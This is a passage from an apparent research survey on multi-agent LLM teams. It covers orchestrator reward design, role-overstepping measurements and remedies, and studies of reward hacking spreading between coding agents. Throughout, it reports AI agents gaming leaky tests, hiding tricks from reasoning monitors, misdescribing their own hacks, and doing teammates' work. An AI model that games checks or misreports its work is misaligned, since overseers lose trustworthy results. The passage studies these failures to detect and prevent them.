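The successful restart that Zhang and colleagues describe is also less impressive than they suggest. The team had to find the area of a quadrilateral whose corners lie where two parabolas cross a circle. The reasoning agent found the four correct corners, restarted, and listed the same corners again. Even after the restart, the meta-thinking agent, which was the planner, calculated the area, and the reasoning agent copied it. The reply before the restart already contained everything the team needed, although Zhang and colleagues say the answer would probably have been wrong or incomplete without the restart.

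An influence reward, like other rewards for contribution, discourages silence, but it could make planting answers more attractive because a planted answer strongly influences the next message.

### The process reward that failed

Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each turn with a process reward model, which judges individual reasoning steps. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, and they attributed this to reward hacking.

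Their formula suggests a different cause, because it adds each turn's score to the importance ratio instead of the reward. This ratio compares how likely the model is to write a turn now with how likely it was when it generated the attempt, so it normally starts at 1. To keep updates small, GRPO stops reinforcing a turn in a successful attempt once the ratio rises past a limit slightly above 1. A turn that scored 0.8 would start at 1.8, well past any usual limit. Training would then ignore the best turns in successful attempts but still discourage good turns in failed ones. If the code followed the printed formula, the collapse is not good evidence that process rewards fail or that agents hacked this one.

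### An orchestrator that works alone

In ReMA, each agent gets a turn in the conversation, even if one of them wastes it. But an orchestrator that creates its own sub-agents can avoid using them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes this problem and a reward designed to prevent it.

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator can create a sub-agent by writing its name and role prompt, then assign it a task. Several sub-agents can work at once. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which can make up to 1,500 tool calls between them. The orchestrator also has its own search, browsing and coding tools, so it can attempt most tasks without sub-agents.

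The Kimi Team uses the term serial collapse for an orchestrator that defaults to working alone when it could delegate. This is a local optimum, meaning that small changes in behaviour do not raise the reward but a larger one would. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate will write poor subtasks and combine the results badly, so its first attempts at delegation may earn less than working alone. If training discourages those attempts, it never gets enough practice to improve.

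To encourage delegation, the Kimi Team added a reward for creating sub-agents. But an orchestrator can earn this reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way, which the report calls spurious parallelism. The team therefore added another reward for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The full reward is

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance),

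where r(parallel) rewards creating sub-agents, r(finish) rewards completed subtasks, and r(performance) measures success on the whole task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counts.

An invented example shows why each addition was needed. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds on 50% of tasks when it works alone and only 40% when it first starts delegating, but would succeed on 65% by delegating with practice. Suppose also that each extra reward is worth up to 0.20 and that sub-agents complete 90% of the real subtasks they receive.

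| Orchestrator's behaviour | Performance only, early | With the parallel reward | With both extra rewards | Performance only, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delegates real parts of the task | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Works alone and creates idle sub-agents | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Works alone and assigns trivial subtasks | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

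When performance is the only reward, an orchestrator gets more reward by working alone than by delegating. The parallel reward, given for creating sub-agents, reverses this, but creating idle sub-agents then gets more reward than real delegation. The finish reward, given for completed subtasks, makes real delegation more rewarding than creating idle sub-agents, but the orchestrator can exploit it by assigning trivial subtasks. Real delegation gets the most reward only after both extra rewards have faded.

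Phasing out the extra rewards works only if the orchestrator has practised real delegation by then. If it has spent training assigning trivial subtasks, it will be no better at dividing a task than when it started, and it may go back to working alone. Removing the rewards too early therefore risks serial collapse, but keeping them too long gives the orchestrator more time to learn to game them.

### Frozen sub-agents and a limit on steps

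The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator. Its sub-agents ran on fixed copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, and the orchestrator treated their replies like any other information from its environment. Freezing the sub-agents avoids having to divide credit for the final answer. It also prevents them from learning to be lazy during this training, although they can still ignore their prompts.

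The team began with smaller sub-agents to save computing power, then switched to larger ones. The smaller sub-agents may have discouraged delegation at first, since weaker sub-agents give the orchestrator more reason to do the work itself.

The training tasks gave the orchestrator another reason to delegate. Many required it to search a large number of independent sources or read very long documents, and a single agent would struggle to finish within the step limit. The prompts contained no instruction to use sub-agents, but delegation raises the chance of success on such tasks, so the performance reward itself favours it.

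The limit applied to "critical steps", not to the total number of steps. At each stage, the measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the busiest sub-agent:

Critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + longest sub-agent's steps).

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to assign work to three sub-agents, which then take 10, 13 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 63 steps evenly, each sub-agent takes 21 and the stage counts as 22. The measure therefore rewards a balanced split. Adding 20 idle sub-agents to either version would not change the count. Critical steps are a reasonable proxy for waiting time, but they leave out most of the computing cost, so a team that pays for every step also needs to count total steps.

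### What the Kimi results show

The Kimi Team tested the model with and without sub-agents on BrowseComp and WideSearch, which measure web research, and on a third benchmark of its own.

| Benchmark | One agent | Orchestrator with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The gain on BrowseComp depends heavily on which single-agent baseline is used. When the single agent discarded its history each time its context filled up, it scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the system with sub-agents. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the single agent running out of context. The system with sub-agents could also do far more work on this test, because each sub-agent could take 100 steps in addition to the orchestrator's 15. The largest remaining gain is on the in-house benchmark, whose tasks the Kimi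 Team designed to reward parallel work.

According to the report, the team reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, with the largest speedups at the highest target scores. Kimi's announcement gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps, which it says translates into a time saving of up to 4.5 times.

These results show that the trained orchestrator could delegate usefully, but not which part of the training made the difference. The report does not give the weights of the extra rewards, the schedule on which they faded, or the results of training without each one. It also gives no rates of serial collapse or spurious parallelism, so it is unclear whether the finish reward eliminated spurious parallelism or only reduced it.

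The parallel reward is easy to misunderstand. Zhang's survey, which is separate from the ReMA study, describes it as a reward for finishing faster than a single agent would, while the Kimi Team describes it as a reward for creating sub-agents. A reward for real speed would give idle sub-agents nothing, so spurious parallelism fits the Kimi Team's description better. Zhang also found no theory of how fast such rewards should fade. In every surveyed work that combined several kinds of reward, the researchers had set the weights by hand.

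### Why more sub-agents need not save time

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, including some that involved web searches, file downloads and long documents. Its design ruled out serial collapse because the orchestrator could not use tools or answer a problem on its own, and could see only part of each problem. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model delegates when it has to, not whether it would choose to. A designer who always wants delegation can impose the same restrictions, but the orchestrator will then have to delegate even the simplest jobs.

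Gao and colleagues measured parallel work in two ways. The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at once, counting only the time when at least one is running. The parallelism gain is the total time taken by all model and tool calls, divided by the elapsed time. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate.

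The parallelism rate can differ from the actual speedup. Suppose an orchestrator plans for 10 minutes, five sub-agents search in parallel for 10 minutes each, and the orchestrator then takes 10 minutes to combine the results. The parallelism rate is 5, but the speedup is only about 2.3, because the calls take 70 minutes in total and the run lasts 30. More sub-agents could shorten the search, but not the planning or the combining, and extra results may take longer to combine.

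Even the parallelism gain can overstate the time saved when the parallelism is spurious. If all five sub-agents ran the same search, the gain would still be 2.3, although one sub-agent would have finished in the same 30 minutes. A fairer test would time a single agent on the same task.

For a fairer comparison of accuracy, Gao and colleagues gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent the same budget as a team orchestrated by the same model, and let it revise its answers until the money ran out. The team still scored higher on three of four tasks, including 40.5 against 31.3 on writing long texts. Delegation can therefore help even without extra spending, although this team could also call on several other models.

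Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten models tested as orchestrators in SwarmBench, by average accuracy. It scored 12.1 on the benchmark's WideSearch questions, compared with the 79.0 that the Kimi Team reported. The scores are not directly comparable, because the two tests used different tools and sub-agents and SwarmBench included only 50 WideSearch questions. But a gap this large suggests that what an orchestrator learns with one set of sub-agents may not carry over to another. Teams that adopt a trained orchestrator should test it with the sub-agents and tools they will use.

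## How gaming passes from one agent to another

The decomposer, the reader and the tutor broke their roles because their own training rewarded it. An agent can also pick up gaming from a teammate, without further training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University trained small coding models until they cheated on their tests, then put them in teams with clean models, which had not had this training. The researchers wanted to know whether the cheating would spread and how it would affect the team's division of work.

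### Training the cheating agents

Hu and colleagues first trained each of four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described three tricks for passing a programming test without solving the problem. After some ordinary instruction training, they used GRPO to train the models on 1,461 hard programming problems. The documents and reward follow the method in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), an AISI replication of earlier work at Anthropic.

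The reward came mainly from a test that all three tricks could fool. All four models learned to use the tricks, even though the documents had described the tricks as misaligned. Two of the models almost never mentioned the trick in their written reasoning, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it. In a separate experiment, the researchers described the tricks in the prompt and told the models not to use them. This delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it, much as the tutor's prompt did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions.

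To audit the programs, the researchers ran each one through a strict evaluator on which the tricks did not work. They counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the leaky test and failed the strict one. They required both the trick and the strict failure because a program that contains a trick might also solve the problem, and a program can fail the strict evaluator for unrelated reasons. The researchers read 400 of the confirmed hacks, and all were real. The rule does not count other kinds of gaming, some of which also pass the strict evaluator, so the rates below are probably too low.

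Two of the trained models then served as "sources" of the habit: a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion.

### Copying a teammate's code

In the simplest experiment, a clean "target" model saw three, five or ten of a source's programs for other problems, then had to solve a new problem. All the programs had passed the leaky test, and the prompt presented them as the team's earlier successes. The researchers tested 14 targets on 163 problems, three times each. The table shows the percentage of confirmed hacks among submissions from seven of the targets.

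| Target | Qwen source, 3 examples | Qwen source, 5 examples | Qwen source, 10 examples | Gemma source, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 73.6 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8 | 72.0 | 76.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 25.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
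| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Most of the open models stayed near zero, but this is only mildly reassuring because some of the weaker ones may have been unable to use the trick rather than unwilling to. That explanation is unlikely for GPT-5.5, which is a strong coder.

The Qwen source's trick spread more easily than the Gemma source's, which had no visible connection to the problem. Hu and colleagues think it helped that the Qwen trick looked like supporting code any programmer might reuse.

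Sources trained on only the documents or only the leaky test spread almost no gaming; the highest rate in any target was 2.1%. However, a Gemma model with neither kind of training, instructed to cheat and encourage others to do so, spread its trick about as well as the trained Gemma source. The targets apparently responded to the code they saw, regardless of how the source had come to write it.

GPT-5.5 hacked more often when it could retry. In this version, the target received the test's error output after a failure and could revise its program for up to eight rounds. With the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 produced a confirmed hack on 14.5% of problems with three examples and 24.9% with ten. An audit of first attempts alone would have missed nearly all of these hacks.

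The feedback rates cover only problems that the target failed on its first attempt, so they are not directly comparable with the rates in the table. For example, if GPT-5.5 first failed on 20 problems out of 100, 24.9% would be about five problems. Claude Opus 4.7's feedback rate with ten examples was 17.9%, compared with 84.9% on first attempts. Its hacks had usually passed the first time, which excluded those problems from the feedback rate.

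A failed attempt also tends to mean that the problem is hard. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on games with planted loopholes and found that most cheated more as the games got harder.

### When the habit grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues next tested whether hacking could spread to agents that never saw the source's programs directly. They arranged six clean agents in a chain, all running the same model. The first saw the source's passing programs, and each later agent saw only the passing programs of the agent before it. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally replaced the hacks. When the researchers used only problems that the model could solve in at most half of its attempts, the hacks persisted in several chains, and they became more common in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains from the Gemma source.

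A formula gives the conditions for growth. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing programs that one agent hands on, and suppose the next agent sees k of those programs. If x is small, the chance that one of them is a hack is about kx. Let θ be the probability that the agent produces a hack after seeing exactly one, and u the probability that it passes the test without a hack after seeing none. About kθx of its attempts are then hacks and about u are other passes, so the new share of hacks is roughly kθx/u. The share has been multiplied by

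R = kθ/u.

The habit spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five programs and copies a single hack 10% of the time, so that kθ = 0.5. If hacks start as 2% of the passing programs, their share changes as follows:

| Passes without a hack (u) | R | Start | After one agent | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 2% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
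| 0.8 | 0.625 | 2% | 1.25% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The agents are equally willing to cheat in both rows. Cheating dies out in the second row because the agents solve more problems honestly, so fewer of the programs they pass on are hacks. A team is therefore most at risk on problems that its agents find hard.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Each agent sees a random sample of the previous agent's passing programs.
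- An agent's behaviour depends only on how many hacks it sees, and stays the same along the chain.
- No agent cheats without having seen a hack, and each has some chance of passing without one.
- Hacks are still rare.

Because of the last assumption, an R below 1 does not guarantee safety once hacks are common. An agent that ignores one example of a hack might copy it after seeing four.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains violated the assumption of constant behaviour. As the trick passed from agent to agent, the agents justified it in code comments more often and more persuasively. On hard problems, the researchers estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example contained a justification, and below 1 when it did not.

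The sixth agent's code also led other models to hack more often. Given five examples of it, Qwen3-235B produced hacks in 66.9% of its submissions, compared with 12.1% when the examples came from the original Gemma source. None of the agents in the chain had trained on the trick, so passing the code through them was enough to make it more likely to induce hacking. Auditors of shared code should look for comments that justify a shortcut.

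The researchers also tested the role of u by adding genuine solutions to the pool from which each agent's examples came. The formula predicted that hacks would stop becoming more common if genuine solutions made up about 53% of the candidates for that pool. With none added, hacks became more common. At 36% they persisted, and at 53% and 69% they declined. The researchers ran only three chains at each level, but the results fit the prediction well.

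### From coder to planner

The source models had learned to cheat while working as coders. Hu and colleagues then prompted them, as planners, to write a plan in words and leave the code to a separate coder. The Qwen source told the coder to cheat in about 72% of its plans, nearly always openly. The Gemma source did so in 31% of its plans and disguised about a third of those instructions as legitimate steps.

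Clean coders carried out some of these plans. GPT-5.5 was not among these coders because its provider's filters prevented a full test. The next table compares the two ways the Qwen source could influence a target, again as percentages of confirmed hacks.

| Target | After seeing five of the source's programs | After receiving the source's plan, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6 | 6.4 |
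| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 16.0 |

The order of the models is almost reversed. Llama 3.3 never copied the trick from the five programs but was the most likely of the six to carry it out from a plan. Perhaps some models don't pick up a trick from an example but will follow an instruction to use it. Whatever the reason, a model that resists one kind of influence may not resist another, so a designer should test each model with the kind of input its role will receive.

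Repeated attempts raised the rates, especially for open models. When the coder had up to 16 attempts and the planner could revise its plan after each failure, Llama 3.3 produced at least one hack on 40.9% of problems. With a clean planner, no coder exceeded 1% in any version of the experiment, so the prompts alone were not enough to cause the cheating.

Changing the model's role did not stop it from gaming, which is a particular concern for teams of agents that share weights. If a designer finds that a coding agent cheats and reassigns the same model to planning, the problem may only move to an earlier step.

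In these teams, the planner and the coder each do their assigned job, but the program does not solve the problem. A role-fidelity probe that checked only who did which job would miss this failure. The decomposer's team showed the opposite pattern, breaking its division of labour but giving more correct answers.

A dishonest plan also creates a conflict between the coder's instructions to implement the plan and to write a correct solution. Designers can avoid this conflict by stating which instruction takes priority and giving the coder a way to reject a plan.

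### Choosing agents and combining their work

An orchestrator can reward a cheating agent without cheating itself. Hu and colleagues asked orchestrators to assign each problem to one of four coders: a source and three clean frontier models. The orchestrators could see each coder's past programs, how often they had passed the leaky test, and an invented size and cost. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the source with a clean version of the same model and changed nothing else.

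Several orchestrators chose the cheating source more often than its clean version, even when the researchers removed the sizes and costs, probably because a high pass rate on a leaky test looks like skill. The orchestrators could have detected the tricks in the programs, but those that favoured the cheating source apparently gave more weight to its pass record.

The researchers suggest that if the team also shares its code, assigning more work to a cheating agent could expose its teammates to more hacks, but they did not test routing and copying together. Counting only passes on a strict test would prevent the cheating agent from gaining an advantage in the first place.

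The researchers also studied aggregators, agents that combine several attempts into one final answer. For each problem, the aggregator received anonymous programs from a source and three clean models, along with their results on the leaky test. The researchers looked only at problems where the source's program had passed.

When at least one clean model's program had also passed, no aggregator delivered a hack more than 1% of the time. When none had, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered one 23.1% of the time with the Qwen source and 42.7% with the Gemma source. The corresponding rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 34.5% and 12.8%, while several other aggregators never delivered one. The prompt always required a final program and did not offer the option of reporting that no candidate was sound. The effect of adding this option would be easy to test.

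### Self-review and separate verifiers

Coders can catch some hacks by reviewing their own work. Before each submission, the researchers asked the coder whether its program solved the problem or only made the tests pass, and told it to rewrite the program if necessary. This lowered the rate of hacks for every coder tested, but most still produced some.

A model's judgement of its own work can be unreliable. After one of the small Qwen models was trained with a prompt that forbade cheating, it could still identify the tricks as cheating when asked about them in general, but when asked about its own use of a trick, it often described the trick as a way to prevent cheating. Coders that don't cheat may judge their own work more honestly, but this result is a reason not to rely on self-review alone.

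A separate verifier, which accepted or rejected the finished program, blocked most hacks. But most verifiers accepted more hacks when their prompt included a message that all the tests had passed. That message came from the leaky test, which the hack had already exploited, so it was not evidence of an honest solution. A verifier's prompt should include test results only if they come from an independent test.

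In another version, the verifier's objections went back to the planner and coder, which could retry up to four times. Although the verifiers were told in the prompt that the tests had passed, every one reduced the share of problems that ended with a delivered hack, and several brought it to zero or close to it.

Even the verifiers that accepted almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Hu and colleagues measured wrong rejections per program and wrongly accepted hacks per problem, so the two rates cannot be added together. After a wrong rejection, the team may need only another round of work to submit a program that the verifier accepts, but if the rejection comes on the last permitted attempt, the team loses a good solution.

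A verifier that checks programs before other agents see them can also stop a habit from spreading. It multiplies R by the ratio of two acceptance rates:

R with verifier = R × (share of hacks accepted ÷ share of other passing programs accepted).

In the earlier example with R = 1.25, a verifier that accepts 70% of hacks and 90% of other passing programs would reduce R to about 0.97, just low enough for a rare habit to die out even though most hacks still get through. At the R of 3.40 estimated for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, a verifier that still accepts 90% of other passing programs would have to accept fewer than about 26% of hacks for the habit to die out. These calculations assume that the verifier's reviews do not change how the agents behave.

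### Spread without planted knowledge

Hu and colleagues deliberately planted knowledge of the tricks and made the test leaky. Their results show that a gaming habit can spread, but not how often a working team would develop one. The experiments also covered only Python problems and three known tricks.

Exploitable tests are fairly common even when no one plans them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five existing benchmarks and found that frontier models could game 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. Models can also learn to game tests by accident when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contain gaming, according to *Countdown-Code*. If another model wrote those examples, it can pass on its gaming even though the two models never work together.

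The target agents' weights did not change in the study by Hu and colleagues, so it is unknown whether a team that trained together would retain a copied trick. It probably would, because a reward based only on passing a leaky test would reinforce the trick.

Vaid found that cheating also spreads among released models with no special training. In these experiments, one visible test contained a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The prompt forbade cheating, but the targets' prompts in Hu and colleagues' copying experiments did not mention it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

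These rates are so high partly because an honest program could never pass the test, so u was zero and every accepted program was a cheat. The model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also studied how cheating spreads through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

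A rejected cheat can still lead other agents to cheat if they can see it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record also cheated. A verifier that blocks a program from delivery should probably also keep it out of the team's record, although Vaid did not test this.

Warnings work much better if they come early. When an honest agent warned its team in chat about a cheat that had no label, 20% of the agents that saw both the cheat and the warning cheated. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how ideas such as a devotion to whales or a belief in AI supremacy spread among agents that were supposed to be writing software together. A brief warning in an agent's prompt, which it read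 before encountering any of these ideas, made it almost immune to them.

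## Role-breaking in workflows that were never trained together

Agents also leave their roles in workflows that nobody has trained on the team's result. A developer may find on the first run that the code-review agent is rewriting the program. Joint training cannot have caused this, so attributing it to the reward requires further evidence.

### How often annotators found a disobeyed role

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. With six expert annotators, they analysed more than 200 tasks and iteratively developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents and poor checking of the result.

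One of the 14 is "disobey role specification". It applies when an agent does not keep to the responsibilities and limits of its role, including when it behaves like another agent. This category made up only 1.5% of the total.

The 14 percentages add up to about 100, so 1.5% is a share of the labelled failures, not of the runs. If 100 runs contained 200 labelled failures, three of those failures would be disobeyed roles, and they would occur in at most three runs. Annotators looking for the cause of a failure may also miss a broken role that did no visible harm.

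A rare kind of failure can still be worth fixing. The ChatDev framework imitates a software company, with agents playing roles such as chief executive and programmer. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive agent the final say in discussions, task success rose by 9.4%. Part of that gain may have come from settling how discussions end rather than from keeping agents in their roles.

### Which roles overstep

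Yang and colleagues, who defined overstepping in *Mind Your Own Role*, found far higher rates by counting tasks instead of failures. They ran ChatDev and a similar framework, MetaGPT, on 2,000 software tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in every role. The table gives the share of tasks in which each role overstepped.

| ChatDev role | Rate | MetaGPT role | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (CEO) | 35.7% | Product manager | 19.2% |
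| Chief product officer (CPO) | 31.9% | Project manager | 15.7% |
| Code reviewer | 18.5% | Quality engineer | 2.1% |
| Programmer | 1.4% | Architect | 0.9% |
| Chief technology officer (CTO) | 1.2% | Engineer | 0.6% |
| Test engineer | 0.7% | | |

In their evaluations, GPT-4o judged whether an agent had overstepped. It counted a violation only if the agent did a teammate's work, not if the agent discussed that work or suggested changes to it. On a sample of 100 outputs, its labels matched human labels 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the role.

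In one run, the code reviewer gave its comments and then added an updated version of the code. Programmers and engineers rarely overstepped, perhaps because writing code is their job. The CTO and the architect also rarely overstepped, although coding is not their job, so the lack of a coding job does not fully explain why other agents started to code.

Zhou and colleagues, who also studied ChatDev, found overstepping in 46.4% of 500 test cases with the same Qwen model. They counted a case as overstepping if an agent crossed its role's boundary at least once in ten turns, so a small risk on each turn can produce a high overall rate. For example, an agent with an independent 6% chance of overstepping on each turn would overstep at least once in 46% of ten-turn conversations.

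The rate also depends on how researchers detect a violation. Zhou and colleagues relied on the marker that ChatDev's agents use to close a discussion. When they also counted badly formatted versions of the marker, the rate rose from 46.4% to 67.0%. On SRDD, a set of 1,200 software requests, they found overstepping in 81.3% of cases. Yang and colleagues used the same framework, dataset and model but found it in 42.7% of tasks. Rates from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing teams.

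### The role-clarity matrix

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a continuous measure of how well a team's behaviour matches its roles. They use a language model to turn each role description, and everything each agent wrote, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. For each agent i and role j, they calculate

sᵢⱼ = cosine similarity of agent i's behaviour and role j's description.

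A softmax then turns each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the shares favour the closest role. In a perfect team, each agent has a share of 1 for its own role and 0 for the others. The role-clarity matrix M contains the differences between the actual shares and these ideal ones. Zhou and colleagues reduce M to a single number, ‖M‖, by squaring its entries, adding them up and taking the square root. The role-clarity score is 1/(1 + ‖M‖).

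An invented example for the planner and solver, with τ = 0.1, shows the calculation:

| Agent | Similarity to planner's role | Similarity to solver's role | Share for planner | Share for solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Solver | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The entries of M are −0.12 and 0.12 for the planner, and 0.02 and −0.02 for the solver. ‖M‖ is about 0.17, so the score is 0.85. If the planner starts solving the problem and its two similarities swap, the score falls to 0.45.

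With a temperature of τ = 1, the same two teams would score 0.54 and 0.51, so a score is hard to interpret unless the temperature is also given. A two-agent team scores exactly 0.5 when each agent's behaviour resembles both roles equally.

The measure may miss planted answers. "Which counties border Pecos County, Texas?" still reads like a planner's sub-question, although the planner has already filled in a name that the solver should have found. Its embedding may be close to the planner's role description, which would keep the score high. Conversely, if two role descriptions are similar, agents that behave perfectly would still get a low score.

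### Fine-tuning on examples of kept roles

To reduce overstepping, Zhou and colleagues collected ChatDev conversations and kept only those in which the CEO and CPO both stayed in their roles. They fine-tuned both agents to imitate these conversations and added a term that penalised a low share for the agent's own role. The training did not reward the team's results. They also trained a version without this term.

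| Qwen agents | Overstepping | Role-clarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 0.533 |
| Fine-tuned without the clarity term | 10.6% | 0.521 |
| Fine-tuned with the clarity term | 8.4% | 0.908 |

Imitating good examples produced nearly all of the reduction. The clarity term removed only another 2.2 percentage points, and with a Llama model, the version without it did slightly better (0.0% versus 0.2%).

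The middle row also casts doubt on the score as a measure of overstepping, the behaviour the researchers wanted to reduce. Overstepping fell by almost 36 points while the score fell slightly. The score rose sharply only when the researchers trained on it directly.

That rise may not reflect better behaviour. The training conversations were fixed texts, so the model could reduce the clarity penalty only by changing how it encoded them. If the fine-tuned model also produced the embeddings for the final evaluation, the score could have risen without any change in what the agents wrote. Recomputing the score with embeddings from a separate model that had not been fine-tuned would settle this.

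Fixing the roles slightly improved the software that the Qwen agents wrote. On SRDD, their overstepping fell from 81.3% to 15.5%, but quality rose only from 0.677 to 0.691. Zhou and colleagues call this quality score a task success rate in their summary, but it averages how complete the code is, whether it compiles and how closely its embedding matches the request. The share of the Qwen agents' programs that compiled fell from 97.1% to 95.6%. The Llama agents' quality score rose more, from 0.617 to 0.676, as their overstepping fell from 62.3% to zero.

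### Steering an agent back to its role

Yang and colleagues changed the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads and writes, without changing its weights. They ran the model on many tasks, each with and without the role prompt, and recorded the activations at one layer. They then averaged the differences to get a "steering vector" v, which captures how the role prompt changes the model's internal state.

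They also trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the activations h, the probability p that the agent was overstepping. As the agent writes each token (a word or part of a word), the method replaces h with

h + α × p × v,

where α sets the overall strength. The correction is therefore small while the agent keeps to its role and grows as the estimated risk rises. In the code reviewer's case, the estimate started to rise before the reviewer wrote any code. With steering, the reviewer instead recommended changes for the programmer to make.

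Yang and colleagues compared steering with other remedies on ChatDev, using Qwen and SRDD:

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original role prompts | 42.7% | 0.755 | 341 s |
| Prompts with a good and a bad example | 25.9% | 0.813 | 294 s |
| A judge that requests rewrites | 15.3% | 0.811 | 461 s |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 11.5% | 0.830 | 228 s |
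| Steering at a constant strength | 5.9% | 0.821 | 207 s |
| Steering adjusted to the estimated risk | 7.8% | 0.838 | 211 s |

Adding two examples to the prompt achieved about two-thirds of the best improvement in quality and needs no access to the model's internals, so a developer should probably try that first. Steering requires editing the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

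### How much harm overstepping does

In the original ChatDev runs, Yang and colleagues found that quality was 20.75% lower on tasks with overstepping, though task difficulty may explain some of that gap. The remedies provide better evidence of overstepping's effect because they change the amount of overstepping on the same set of tasks.

If overstepping caused the whole 20.75% gap, reducing the share of affected tasks from 42.7% to 7.8% would raise average quality by about 8%. With steering, average quality rose by 11%. Under the same assumption, the quality of the Qwen team that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned would have risen by about 16%, but it rose by only 2%.

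The two studies detected overstepping differently, and their remedies could affect quality in ways other than reducing overstepping. For example, a vector that strengthens the role prompt may help an agent follow all of its instructions, including those about the software. Steering at a constant strength gave the lowest rate of overstepping but lower quality than adjusted steering, and it sometimes made agents that were already keeping to their roles write nonsense. Overstepping probably does some harm in ChatDev, but these results do not show how much.

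With steering, the Qwen team finished in 38% less time and used 36% fewer tokens. The speedup is easier to explain, because a reviewer that rewrites the program produces text that the programmer may have to read, reconcile or replace.

### Checking each message against a role contract

A developer who cannot edit a model's activations can check its messages instead. *ATC* (Agent Trajectory Control; Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) holds back each message until a controller has compared it with the sender's role. The controller measures how far the message departs from the role's usual behaviour and how closely it resembles other roles. It also checks for kinds of statement the role may not make and breaches of a written contract. If the message fails, a model rewrites it and the controller checks it again before any teammate can read it.

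Maliha and colleagues tested a team of 12 agents, built from at least five model families, on simulated company workflows. With ATC, the team succeeded on 76.4% of tasks, compared with 59.2% for role prompts alone and 66.8% for the best alternative, a workflow with a fixed order of communication. ATC used about 14% more tokens and took a third longer than role prompts alone. An automated judge rated 93.5% of turns as consistent with the agent's role, up from 67.4%.

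The method depends on the contract. If the planner's contract doesn't prohibit stating the answer, the controller may let a planted answer through. Maliha and colleagues also warn that strict contracts can block useful work that several roles legitimately share.

### Do agents fail to follow the role, or follow something else?

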